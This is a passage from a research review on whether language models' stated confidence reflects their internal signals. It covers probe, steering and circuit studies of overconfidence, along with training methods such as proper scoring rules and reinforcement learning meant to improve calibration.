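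Kumaran and colleagues used regressions to compare how well the answer's token log-probabilities and the newline's activations predicted Gemma's rating. Six summaries of the log-probabilities (the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10.0% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%. As far as these regressions can measure, most of what determines the rating is therefore not in the token probabilities.

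They also intervened at the colon just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token. If the rating were a readout of the signals that produced the answer, changing this token should change the rating. Steering, restoring and averaging there all had no effect. A regression on its activations explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, against about 75% for the newline. (The newline's figure is higher here than in the first comparison, probably because the regressions penalised large weights differently.)

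This is good evidence against a purely first-order account of the rating. However, the 38% measures what a regression can extract at layer 40, not what the network uses, because changes to the newline affect the rating most much earlier, at layers 21 to 25. A separate signal is also not necessarily a better one. The mean log-probability of the answer predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71, so some of the extra variance in the rating may be bias or noise.

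The two signals could also coexist. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that differences between answer logits support the decision itself, while stated confidence may add a broader evaluation of the answer.

### Why a separate signal helps with errors

A model that always gives its most probable answer needs some signal other than that probability to detect a confident mistake, such as the wrong answer at 0.97 in the earlier example. A low probability can still indicate that the answer may be wrong, so Kumaran's claim that a purely first-order system can't detect errors at all is too strong.

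In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. They then tried to predict which of the 1,764 wrong answers Gemma would reject. Token probabilities predicted this about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The confidence Gemma had stated earlier reached 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the analysis, and a probe on its activations at the newline after each answer reached 0.958.

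That last number measures how well the newline predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma had in effect reached its verdict before the prompt asked for one, and it judged about two-thirds of the wrong answers to be right.

The newline also carried a little information about whether Gemma could fix a mistake. Among 856 errors where Gemma changed its answer on a second attempt, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance.

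The researchers ran a similar causal test on error detection, measured by d′, which is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as it distinguishes them better. Corrupting the answer cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline alone brought it back to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, compared with 24% for ratings. Averaging out only the newline had no effect. Averaging out the last answer token seriously impaired error detection in the early and middle layers, and at some middle layers averaging out the newline as well impaired it further. The two tokens therefore seem to carry overlapping copies of the same evaluation.

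### Does the rating give access to an internal state?

Cached retrieval meets the causal parts of Lindsey's criteria for introspection fairly well. The swap experiment changed the model's report without changing the prompt, so the report depends on the internal state. In Gemma, which wrote no reasoning, the stored signal also reached the rating without passing through further text.

This state forms when the network reads the finished answer, and the activations that produced the answer's first token have no detectable effect on it. The model can also evaluate answers it didn't write. In the error-detection study, Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o, which the prompt attributed to a "candidate". It accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers under the same label. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Gemma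 knew the right answer to most of the questions GPT-4o's answers were written for, while its own errors came from questions it had failed. Still, Gemma seems to evaluate both kinds of answer in the same way. The probe trained on its own answers also predicted its verdicts on clearly wrong answers from GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.84.

The rating is therefore a report on an internal state, but that state is the model's opinion of an answer, not a record of how uncertain the model was while choosing it. The report counts as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but probably not under Song and colleagues', because an outsider can judge the same text, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama3-70B's answers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

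The model's opinion of its answer may also not be mainly about whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the model's internal state just after the answer was more closely related to whether the model would later stand by the answer than to whether the answer was correct.

### Components that push the rating up

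A stored evaluation doesn't explain why models rate so many wrong answers highly. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. It used two sets of open factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen, and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

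A written rating does not change smoothly with the network's activations, so researchers tracing a rating back through the network needed a quantity that does. They took the average logit of six high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average logit of six low ones, from 0 to 30, at the point where the model is about to write its rating. The larger this score, the more the model favours a high rating. Subtracting the low ratings' average guards against mistaking a general loss of signal for a drop in confidence.

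They then built pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, and the second prompt replaced this with the correct answer, "politician". They kept the cases where the correct answer made the score drop sharply, meaning the model was much more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the connections between components that carried the difference. For each connection, they multiplied the change in its signal between the two prompts by how strongly the score responds to that signal, averaging the response over five steps between them. The product estimates the connection's contribution without a separate test for each of the more than half a million connections. Removing the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the score.

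They also added up the contributions for each component. In Qwen, nearly all of the ten most important components were MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and most of these were in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, the most important component was an attention head in layer 14, followed by an MLP block near the end. At least eight of the top ten components were the same across question sets.

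Finally, they tried to correct the ratings by steering only these ten components. At the point where the rating begins, they subtracted part of the average difference between the wrong-answer and right-answer prompts, and tested several strengths on every question in each dataset. The table shows the calibration error before the intervention and at the best strength. It also shows the result of Platt scaling on the four combinations where the researchers compared it with steering. Platt scaling is a standard correction that fits a curve from stated ratings to the observed share of correct answers, without changing the network.

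| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE with steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

The improvement is large on open questions and smaller on MMLU. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. But Platt scaling did better in all four comparisons, even though Zhao and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same questions they reported results on. They don't claim to beat such methods, and they treat the improvement mainly as further evidence that these components cause the inflated ratings.

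Part of the improvement may also come from lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the ten components' activations with a fixed average gave the lowest ECE (0.018, versus 0.063 for moderate steering) but a worse Brier score (0.161 versus 0.146). Replacing the activations probably made the ratings better calibrated on average but less informative about individual answers.

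A bigger problem is that the components don't respond to whether the answer is correct. In a control with Qwen on PopQA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with a different wrong one. The score fell by 7.7 for a plausible answer such as "priest" and by 8.7 for an unrelated phrase such as "board game", compared with 8.5 for the correct answer. Inserting the plausible wrong answer also identified the same ten components. They conclude that these components produce a rating for whatever answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The top ten components were entirely different in cases where inserting the correct answer raised the model's confidence, so the circuit describes the confident mistakes they selected, not ratings in general.

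These results are compatible with cached retrieval. Zhao and colleagues traced activity at the point where the rating begins, mostly in the middle and later layers, which is roughly where Gemma's final colon retrieves the stored evaluation. Activity at that stage could inflate the rating regardless of what was stored at the newline. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models.

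Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found that certainty instead seemed to be the default in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model short stories in which, for example, a pencil might be in either of two boxes, asked whether it was in one of them, and broke down the network's MLP computations into simpler units called features. Many shared features supported certainty, and a small group of dedicated features had to override it before the model expressed doubt. When the doubt signal was too weak, the model sounded certain.

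Amplifying the 20 strongest uncertainty features made the model write "might" or something similar in 32 of 34 cases where it had wrongly sounded certain. When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, amplifying the same features changed only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. In those cases the model had given the top rating an average probability of 95%, which was too high for the features to shift. In this small model, the features that produce hedged wording have almost no effect on its confidence ratings.

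## Why does stated confidence differ from what can be read inside the model?

Gemma's confidence rating draws on a stored evaluation of its answer, but the rating can still be a poor summary of what the network contains. Researchers measure the difference by scoring a probe and the model's stated confidence on the same answers.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and some retrieved articles, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on activations from layer 21 to predict whether the answer would turn out to be right.

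Over 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The stated probability was less well calibrated, though, with an expected calibration error of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were close to the model's actual success rate, but those above 0.5 were too high. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

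Two general-purpose models from the GLM family, made by Zhipu AI, did worse on the same kind of question.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Here, too, stated confidence ranked answers less accurately than the probe did. The probes may have had an unfair advantage, because they read activations from the reasoning, where the model had sometimes already written down its answer or a probability. When the researchers removed those cases, the probe still led by 0.110 AUROC in GLM-4.5-Air and by 0.055 in GLM-4.7-Flash, though the margin of error for GLM-4.7-Flash includes zero.

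The difference in ECE is less interesting than the difference in ranking. A probe learns its scale from graded answers, so its calibration depends on how researchers build it as well as on the activations. Sarfati and colleagues found that another type of probe on the forecasting model, one that weights tokens by a learned attention score, ranked answers about as well but was persistently overconfident. Researchers can also rescale a model's stated confidence. In a maths test on a Qwen3-8B that the team had trained to state its confidence, rescaling the stated numbers with a fitted curve gave them an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, though the probe still ranked answers better.

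### Two directions in one network

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation of the gap. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model problems without mentioning confidence and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They then trained a linear probe to predict how often the model would solve each problem in 50 tries. In the Qwen base model, activation along the probe's direction correlated with the binned success rate at r = 0.80. On new questions, such probes explained up to 55% of the variation in success rate.

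In a separate prompt, they asked the model only how sure it was that it could solve the problem, and trained another probe to predict the number it gave. This probe explained up to 85% of the variation in that number. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing the same way).

Because the accuracy and confidence directions are perpendicular, a change along the accuracy direction doesn't change the value along the confidence direction, just as walking north doesn't change how far east you are. If the network's rating depends only on the confidence direction, information stored along the accuracy direction can't affect it.

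Perpendicular directions can still hold related values, though. Latitude and longitude are measured along perpendicular directions, but Norway's coast runs from southwest to northeast, so a coastal town's latitude is a good guide to its longitude. Nearly perpendicular directions are also common in a large network. Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017.

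Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of up to ten directions for each quantity. The best-matched combinations from the two sets had a correlation between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and at most 0.40. The directions for one quantity explained less than 6% of the variation in the other. In these models, the two signals overlap only a little, so a rating that followed one would be a poor guide to the other.

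The relationship between the activations for stated confidence and those for success also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for questions the model rated low from the average for questions it rated high, and did the same for questions it usually failed and usually solved. When the model only rated its confidence, the two differences had a cosine of up to +0.26. When one prompt asked it both to solve the problem and to rate its confidence, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the activations that went with high ratings pointed largely away from those that went with success. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They conjecture that the model treats signs of effort as signs of engagement rather than difficulty, which would inflate its confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

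The name is probably wrong. The combined prompt they print asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, so reasoning can't have contaminated the activations. The reversal must come from the wording of the prompt or from the model preparing for two tasks. Their advice to collect the rating in a separate pass may still be sound, because steering the rating under the combined prompt also lowered the model's accuracy.

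Under the confidence-only prompt, steering reliably changed the stated confidence. Mistral's average rating on maths problems was 64.7 out of 100 without steering, 23.1 after a strong push down and 99.0 after a strong push up. To build the steering direction, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the prompt, some of which told the model to be extremely unsure of itself, and compared high and low ratings of the same question. This removes differences in difficulty, which are most of what could link the rating to the model's chance of success, so the direction probably captures how boldly the model rates itself.

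They then used the steering to correct the ratings. For each new question, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then applied the steering strength that had produced a matching rating on average in tests on other questions. On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen, a reduction of 70% to 91%.

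That is a large improvement, but the probe produced the corrected number, and steering only made the model write it. Showing users the probe's estimate directly would have served them as well. Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to read it out. Their correction shows that a model can be made to state a well-calibrated number, but not that the network can produce that number without the probe.

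### Signals that the answer leaves out

A probe may also detect something that a confidence rating was never meant to measure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave arithmetic problems with two to four steps to models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They put an error in an earlier step, such as 3 + 3 where the problem called for 3 × 3, and recalculated the later steps from the wrong result. A linear probe told corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model.

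The models' wording did not reflect this. Four of the five configurations never hedged in 258 responses each. When a prompt demanded a confidence score, the scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both. Goel and colleagues conclude that stated confidence depends on whether the output looks plausible, not on whether the steps behind it are correct, so a neat final number can get the highest score even though it rests on a wrong one. However, they publish no figures for this collapse and ran no experiment that varied how plausible the output looked.

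The probe would not have helped a user much either. It was no better than chance at predicting which problems the model would get wrong because of the planted error (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53), so a rating that used its signal would have been no better at predicting failure. The test was hard because a planted error can only spoil a problem that the model would otherwise have solved, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.

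It's also unclear how much of the corruption signal the network computed itself. A probe on the averaged token vectors, before any layer had processed them, scored about 0.91, so much of the signal must have come from the numbers in the text. However, the main probe kept an AUROC above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training, which suggests it wasn't only memorising what each type looks like.

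Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared different forms of report on the same event. The benchmark alters a model's activations, usually at layer 16, while the model works on an ordinary test question, and leaves them unchanged in control runs. It then asks the model whether its computation changed and how sure it is of that answer. Across eight models, no yes-or-no report distinguished altered runs from control runs by more than a negligible margin. For the two models tested most, the AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 matched pairs, where 0.5 is chance level.

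Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on all 94 altered runs and all 96 control runs, so its yes-or-no report had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. But its confidence in that answer averaged 0.620 on altered runs and 0.858 on control runs, and this confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. If we treat the confidence as a probability, the model gave a change about a 38% chance on altered runs and a 14% chance on control runs. Both are under 50%, so the yes-or-no answer is "no" in either case and the difference is lost.

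Most of the eight models showed neither effect. GLM-4-9B's confidence had a weaker link to the alteration, with an AUROC of 0.571 that was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other six had none. Ferrara singled out the two largest results without correcting for having tested eight models, and treats only Qwen's as established. Qwen's confidence could also have dropped because the alteration disturbed the network and made it write lower numbers, not because the model was reporting the disturbance.

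The activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. A probe at the altered layer identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, and probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test cases. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes got all 200 test trials right. These results concern artificial changes to activations, not doubt about an answer, and a model that misses such changes could still report ordinary uncertainty reasonably well.

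### Longer reasoning and other questions

Stated confidence might improve if the model could consider more alternatives before giving a number. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this on DeepSeek R1-32B with 270 questions on facts and mathematics. They made the model reason for a fixed number of tokens by adding "Wait," whenever it was about to stop early. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%.

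On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but hardly changed accuracy (51% to 53%), so better answers can't explain the gain. The model remained overconfident even with reasoning, giving its wrong answers an average confidence of about 80%.

To find out where the better ratings came from, Podolak and Verma gave the reasoning text to another model, GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the spread of this prediction to measure uncertainty. With the longest reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no uncertainty signal it can consult directly, and that its confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down.

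The evidence only partly supports this. The report would fail Song and colleagues' test for introspection if an outsider could get an equally good estimate from the text. The reader's estimates were as reliable as DeepSeek's own ratings, but the two correlated at only 0.57, so the reader did not reproduce those ratings. The prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the text the reader saw included DeepSeek's remarks about its own doubt.

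Podolak and Verma's results don't show that the model lacks an internal uncertainty signal, because they didn't examine activations. Their comparison method also suggests that such a signal exists. They sampled ten short answers to each question without reasoning, grouped the ones that meant the same thing and computed the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The model's uncertainty was therefore already present in its distribution of answers before it reasoned, though it couldn't state it in a single short reply.

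Longer reasoning doesn't always change a model's stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter version of their forecasting model answer with its reasoning left empty. The confidence it stated for each question was nearly the same as with full reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. This model had the relevant articles in its prompt, and its developer had trained it on questions of this kind, so reasoning probably helped it less than it helped DeepSeek.

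A percentage also covers only one answer and leaves out the other candidates. In *SelfReflect* (2025), Kirchhoff, Füger and colleagues asked models to summarise all the answers they considered possible and how likely each was. For the battle in the earlier example, a good summary might be "most likely 1364, but possibly 1346". They scored each summary by how closely it matched the distribution of answers the model actually gives. All the models tested failed to produce faithful summaries, and neither reasoning nor fine-tuning solved the problem. When the researchers sampled several answers and put them in the prompt, the models summarised them faithfully. So models can describe a spread of answers, but they seem to have difficulty accessing it without first writing the answers out.

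Another possibility is that confidence is a poor thing to ask about. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. For most models, low effort or high ability predicted success better than high confidence did. On standard tasks, the best scale beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points in proprietary models and 8.4 in open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Choosing the best scale after seeing the results exaggerates these gains somewhat, but effort and ability were best too often for chance to explain it.

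Effort ratings were also less inflated than confidence ratings. They predicted failure best on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, whereas ability and confidence ratings did better on tasks that need recall. Part of the gap between words and internal signals may therefore depend on what the model is asked to rate. People often write about being confident in ways that have little to do with being right, and a model may have learned those habits more thoroughly for "confidence" than for "effort". A rating of effort may also be a judgement of how hard the task looks, which an outsider could make from the same text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues neither claim that their ratings involve introspection nor test for it.

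### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A rival explanation is that probes find information the model never uses. If so, the gap between the probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence is not a failure to report, because the model had nothing to report. This objection arises because researchers train probes on graded answers, so a probe's weights contain what it learned from the grades.

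If a model's activations encode only that a question is about combinatorics, a probe trained on enough graded examples can still learn that the model usually fails at combinatorics. The model has never seen those grades and may not associate the topic with its own failures. In that case, the probe predicts the failures using information the model lacks.

A serious problem for Miao and Ungar's result is that their accuracy direction may represent how hard a question is, with the probe learning how that difficulty relates to the model's chance of success. They recorded activations before the model began its answer and used them to predict its success rate over many tries, which depends largely on the question's difficulty. Much of their evidence comes from maths, where Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations predicted a model's success as well as its own did. Miao and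 Ungar made no comparison with a second model.

Goel and colleagues accept this objection for their own probe. They claim only that the corruption signal can be decoded, and say there is no evidence that the model uses it when it answers. In one experiment, when the probe detected a planted error, they had the model redo the previous step and continue from the new result. The probe then flagged an error in 32% to 39% of cases instead of 96% to 100%, but the models' answers were no more accurate. They take this as a sign that what the probe detects may not be what causes the wrong answers. The result is hard to interpret, though, because weak models may have replaced the planted error with one of their own.

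The best evidence against the objection comes from an experiment by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues. When they swapped Gemma's stored evaluations between trials, its ratings changed to match. But those evaluations, like the signal Lu's correctness probes picked up, were closer to the model's opinion of its answer than to whether the answer was right. The stated number may therefore report the model's opinion fairly faithfully, while a probe trained on grades estimates something else. That would also explain why Miao and Ungar found two directions.

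The forecasting study has some evidence that stated confidence is connected to what a probe reads inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles from the prompt or inserted fake ones, 1,792 changes in all, and compared the shift in the stated probability with the shift in the probe's estimate. The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast noticeably but left the written reasoning unaffected, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. This agreement would be unlikely if the probe read information with no bearing on the model's forecasts. But it is only a correlation, because both numbers could respond separately to the same change in the prompt.

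Steering along the accuracy direction would be a more direct test. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction, and they removed the accuracy directions only from the data their probes read, not from the running network. If steering along the accuracy direction changed the model's ratings or made it more willing to decline a question, the model would be using the signal but reporting it badly. If nothing changed, the signal would be available to researchers but not to the model, and better prompts would be unlikely to bring it out. In either case, a developer who only wants to catch wrong answers could use the probe.

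## Does training change the internal signal or only how it is put into words?

If a network holds information about its likely errors that its stated confidence leaves out, some form of training should get the model to report it. Several teams have trained models to state their confidence more accurately. The last layers may have learned to put an existing signal into words, or the network may have learned to compute a signal it didn't have before. A user can't tell which from the stated percentage alone.

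### A loss that rewards an accurate number

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model on its own graded answers without giving it any target percentage. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". The researchers then take the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100, rescaled so that the 101 probabilities add up to 1. With qᵢ as the probability of the number i, and y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

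loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss is the squared difference between the confidence the model writes and the outcome, averaged over the numbers it might write, weighted by their probabilities. Confidence is converted from a percentage to a fraction, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, a model certain to write 99 has a loss of 0.98, and one certain to write 5 has a loss of 0.0025.

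Because y is always 0 or 1, the loss might seem to push every number to an extreme, but over many questions it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.667. A model that states 90% pays 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so its average cost is 0.667 × 0.01 + 0.333 × 0.81, or 0.276. A model that states 67% pays 0.109 when right and 0.449 when wrong, for an average of 0.222. In general, if the true chance is η, the average cost of stating p is

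η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = η(1 − η) + (p − η)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when p equals η. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. The model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to η.

The loss formula doesn't depend on how the model arrived at p, so the model could lower its loss either by reading its own uncertainty or by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. Li and colleagues tested how well a model can do without access to the state behind the answer by training Llama 3.1 8B to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Over five datasets, Llama's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, against 0.595 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers, and a lower ECE (0.097 against 0.164). About three-quarters of the AUROC lead came from one dataset, so it is safer to conclude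 that Llama did as well as GPT-4o than that it did better. In another test, the version of Llama trained on its own answers had an average AUROC of 0.643 when it stated its confidence before answering, compared with 0.674 when it answered first, so much of what it had learned didn't require a written answer.

The training used 2,000 graded answers to HotpotQA questions, which combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. On new HotpotQA questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while its AUROC rose only from 0.688 to 0.738, so most of the gain was in the scale of the confidence scores, not their ranking. The scoring rule determines the best solution but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The same method reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on these questions from 0.631 to 0.421, which is still poor.

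### Reading the layers before and after

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined the internals of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training. They used reinforcement learning, sampling several responses to each question and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response that stated confidence p scored 2p − p² if it was right and −p² if it was wrong. This is ConfTuner's squared gap with the sign reversed, plus one point for a right answer.

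| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

A model this overconfident would improve on the last three rows just by lowering every confidence it stated. But training also made its stated confidence more informative. On questions where the model stated a confidence of at least 0.7, 24% of its repeated attempts were right before training and 78% were right after.

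To find where in the network this change happened, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts the vectors from earlier layers into token scores. This roughly shows which token the network would favour if it stopped at that layer. They applied it at the position of the confidence number and grouped the digits into low, middle and high. In the untrained model, most of the probability ended up on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted it to low digits for many wrong answers and to more moderate digits for right ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that the signal was already there and that training sharpened the late step that puts it into words.

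They support this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same examples relative to one another. A value of 1.0 means the arrangements are identical. At the confidence position, CKA between the untrained and trained models stayed close to 1.0 at every layer. For comparison, they trained another copy to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. Its weights changed by a similar amount, but its late layers drifted away from the original arrangement. So CKA can detect a deeper change, and training on stated confidence didn't produce one.

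This evidence is limited because both methods can miss changes inside the model. CKA mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, so it could stay near 1.0 even if training added a new signal along one direction with little variation. The logit lens detects only information that already favours particular tokens. If training had taught the middle layers a new way to judge difficulty, the lens might show nothing until the late layers, where the digits appear.

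Guo and colleagues also found that replacing the activations at the confidence digit barely changed the output, while replacing activations at random points in the reasoning changed it more. They take this as a sign that the confidence number draws on information spread across the reasoning, but call the result suggestive because the experiment changes one token at a time.

A baseline in one of their later tests is better evidence that the network already contained usable information about its errors before training. A classifier trained on the untrained model's activations flagged 85.6% of the model's wrong answers. Of the answers it flagged, 88.9% were wrong, compared with 72.6% of all answers.

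Guo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. In an idealised small training step, the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence gets a reward of −0.81 and one stated with 0.3 confidence gets −0.09, so training shifts probability from the first to the second. The step can't produce a response that previously had zero probability, and Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model improves without gaining new knowledge. But softmax gives every token some probability, so this limit excludes almost no responses. The argument also covers only a single step, and after thousands of steps the network may compute things it didn't compute before.

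### A preregistered failure and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) began with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was much less informative than its activations. When asked to answer trivia questions and give a percentage for its confidence, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its activations reached 0.837.

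Cacioli registered the design and the rules for judging the outcome before collecting results. Gemma answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and Cacioli trained it to state a confidence based on the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this target self-consistency, but it depends on an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target is 5%. The experiment therefore trained the model to predict its success rate, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to report output consistency.

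Each training example contained the model's most common answer to a question. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where that answer was correct, because he didn't want to train the model to write wrong answers. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which required him to stop under the registered rules.

The filter had caused the problem by removing all 729 questions that the model had never answered correctly, which would have taught it to write 5%. Of the questions that remained, 963 had ten correct answers out of ten, so at least 87% of the examples taught the model to write 95%. With almost no examples of low confidence, the model could minimise its loss by writing 95% every time.

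Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence targets among the questions as a control, the AUROC was 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. The model trained on the unshuffled targets almost always stated one of two confidence levels. It stated 5% on 494 of the 1,000 test questions and was right on 22.3% of them, and it stated 95% on 498 and was right on 77.1%.

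This result is weaker evidence than a preregistered success, because Cacioli changed the design after seeing it fail and tested the new version on the same 1,000 questions. Researchers who are free to adjust a failed design can usually find some version that works, and preregistration protects against this only for the version it describes. A fluke seems unlikely here, since the diagnosis is simple and the effect is large. But the result comes from one model and one random seed, and Cacioli calls it exploratory and asks for a replication.

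The rescued model's accuracy also fell, to 49.7%. Its training included wrong answers labelled with 5% confidence, and it may have learned to produce answers that are easier to sort into good and bad. The result shows that Gemma can learn to give answers and confidence that match, but not that it became better at judging the answers it used to give.

### Habits that limit reinforcement learning

Low-confidence examples are also scarce when a model learns from its own samples. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models gave wrong answers the same few high confidence values as right ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues call this initial habit the confidence prior.

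Reinforcement learning can reward a number only if the model writes it. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a number equals the probability of writing it multiplied by how much its reward exceeds the model's average reward. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of being right and states either 0.95, 99% of the time, or 0.3, 1% of the time. If the penalty is the squared gap between the stated number and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the average penalty is 0.633 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.3. The push towards 0.3 is only 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong, although the difference in average penalty would be the same.

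After such training, Qwen3-8B still adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

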